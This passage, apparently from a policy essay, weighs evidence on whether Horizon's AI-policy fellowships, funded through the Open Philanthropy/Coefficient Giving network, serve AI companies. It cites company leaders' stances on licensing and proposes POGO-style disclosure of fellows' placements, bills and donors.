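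The companies' own positions don't settle whether the fellowships serve industry. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to require licences. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Anthropic had closer ties than OpenAI to Open Philanthropy's leaders, so Clark's opposition is some evidence against the idea that the network promoted licensing on the company's behalf. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spent money against candidates who favour regulation, as one would expect if Sacks is right. The call by company heads for a slower pace in September 2026 is harder to interpret. They may have wanted to protect their lead, which would fit the view that the fellowships serve industry, or the safety movement may have won them over, which would fit Sacks's view.

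Holly Elmore reports that Coefficient Giving refused to fund PauseAI US. This is some evidence against the charge that the funder is simply buying restrictions on AI, since it would then have an obvious reason to support her. But Coefficient Giving may still prefer milder rules, and many people in Sacks's camp oppose those too.

Horizon's hosts are hard to classify. They have included the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and a House committee that deals with competition from China. In 2026 Horizon also began recruiting experienced people for rapid placement in the executive branch, although an adviser to the president had attacked Horizon's original donor. Horizon evidently expected some of the administration's offices to accept its fellows. Those offices may have just needed staff, and their willingness to take a fellow is weak evidence of what advice she gives.

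The best evidence would be a record of what fellows worked on, but POGO found that the public rarely learns which bills a congressional fellow has helped with. POGO also sends its own fellows to Congress, and for each one it publishes the stipend, the supervising office and a promise not to work on anything that benefits POGO. Horizon could publish the same details and, after each placement, add the bills the fellow worked on and the names of Horizon's largest donors. Researchers could then check whether fellows worked on rules that Anthropic supported, rules it opposed, or mostly on something else.
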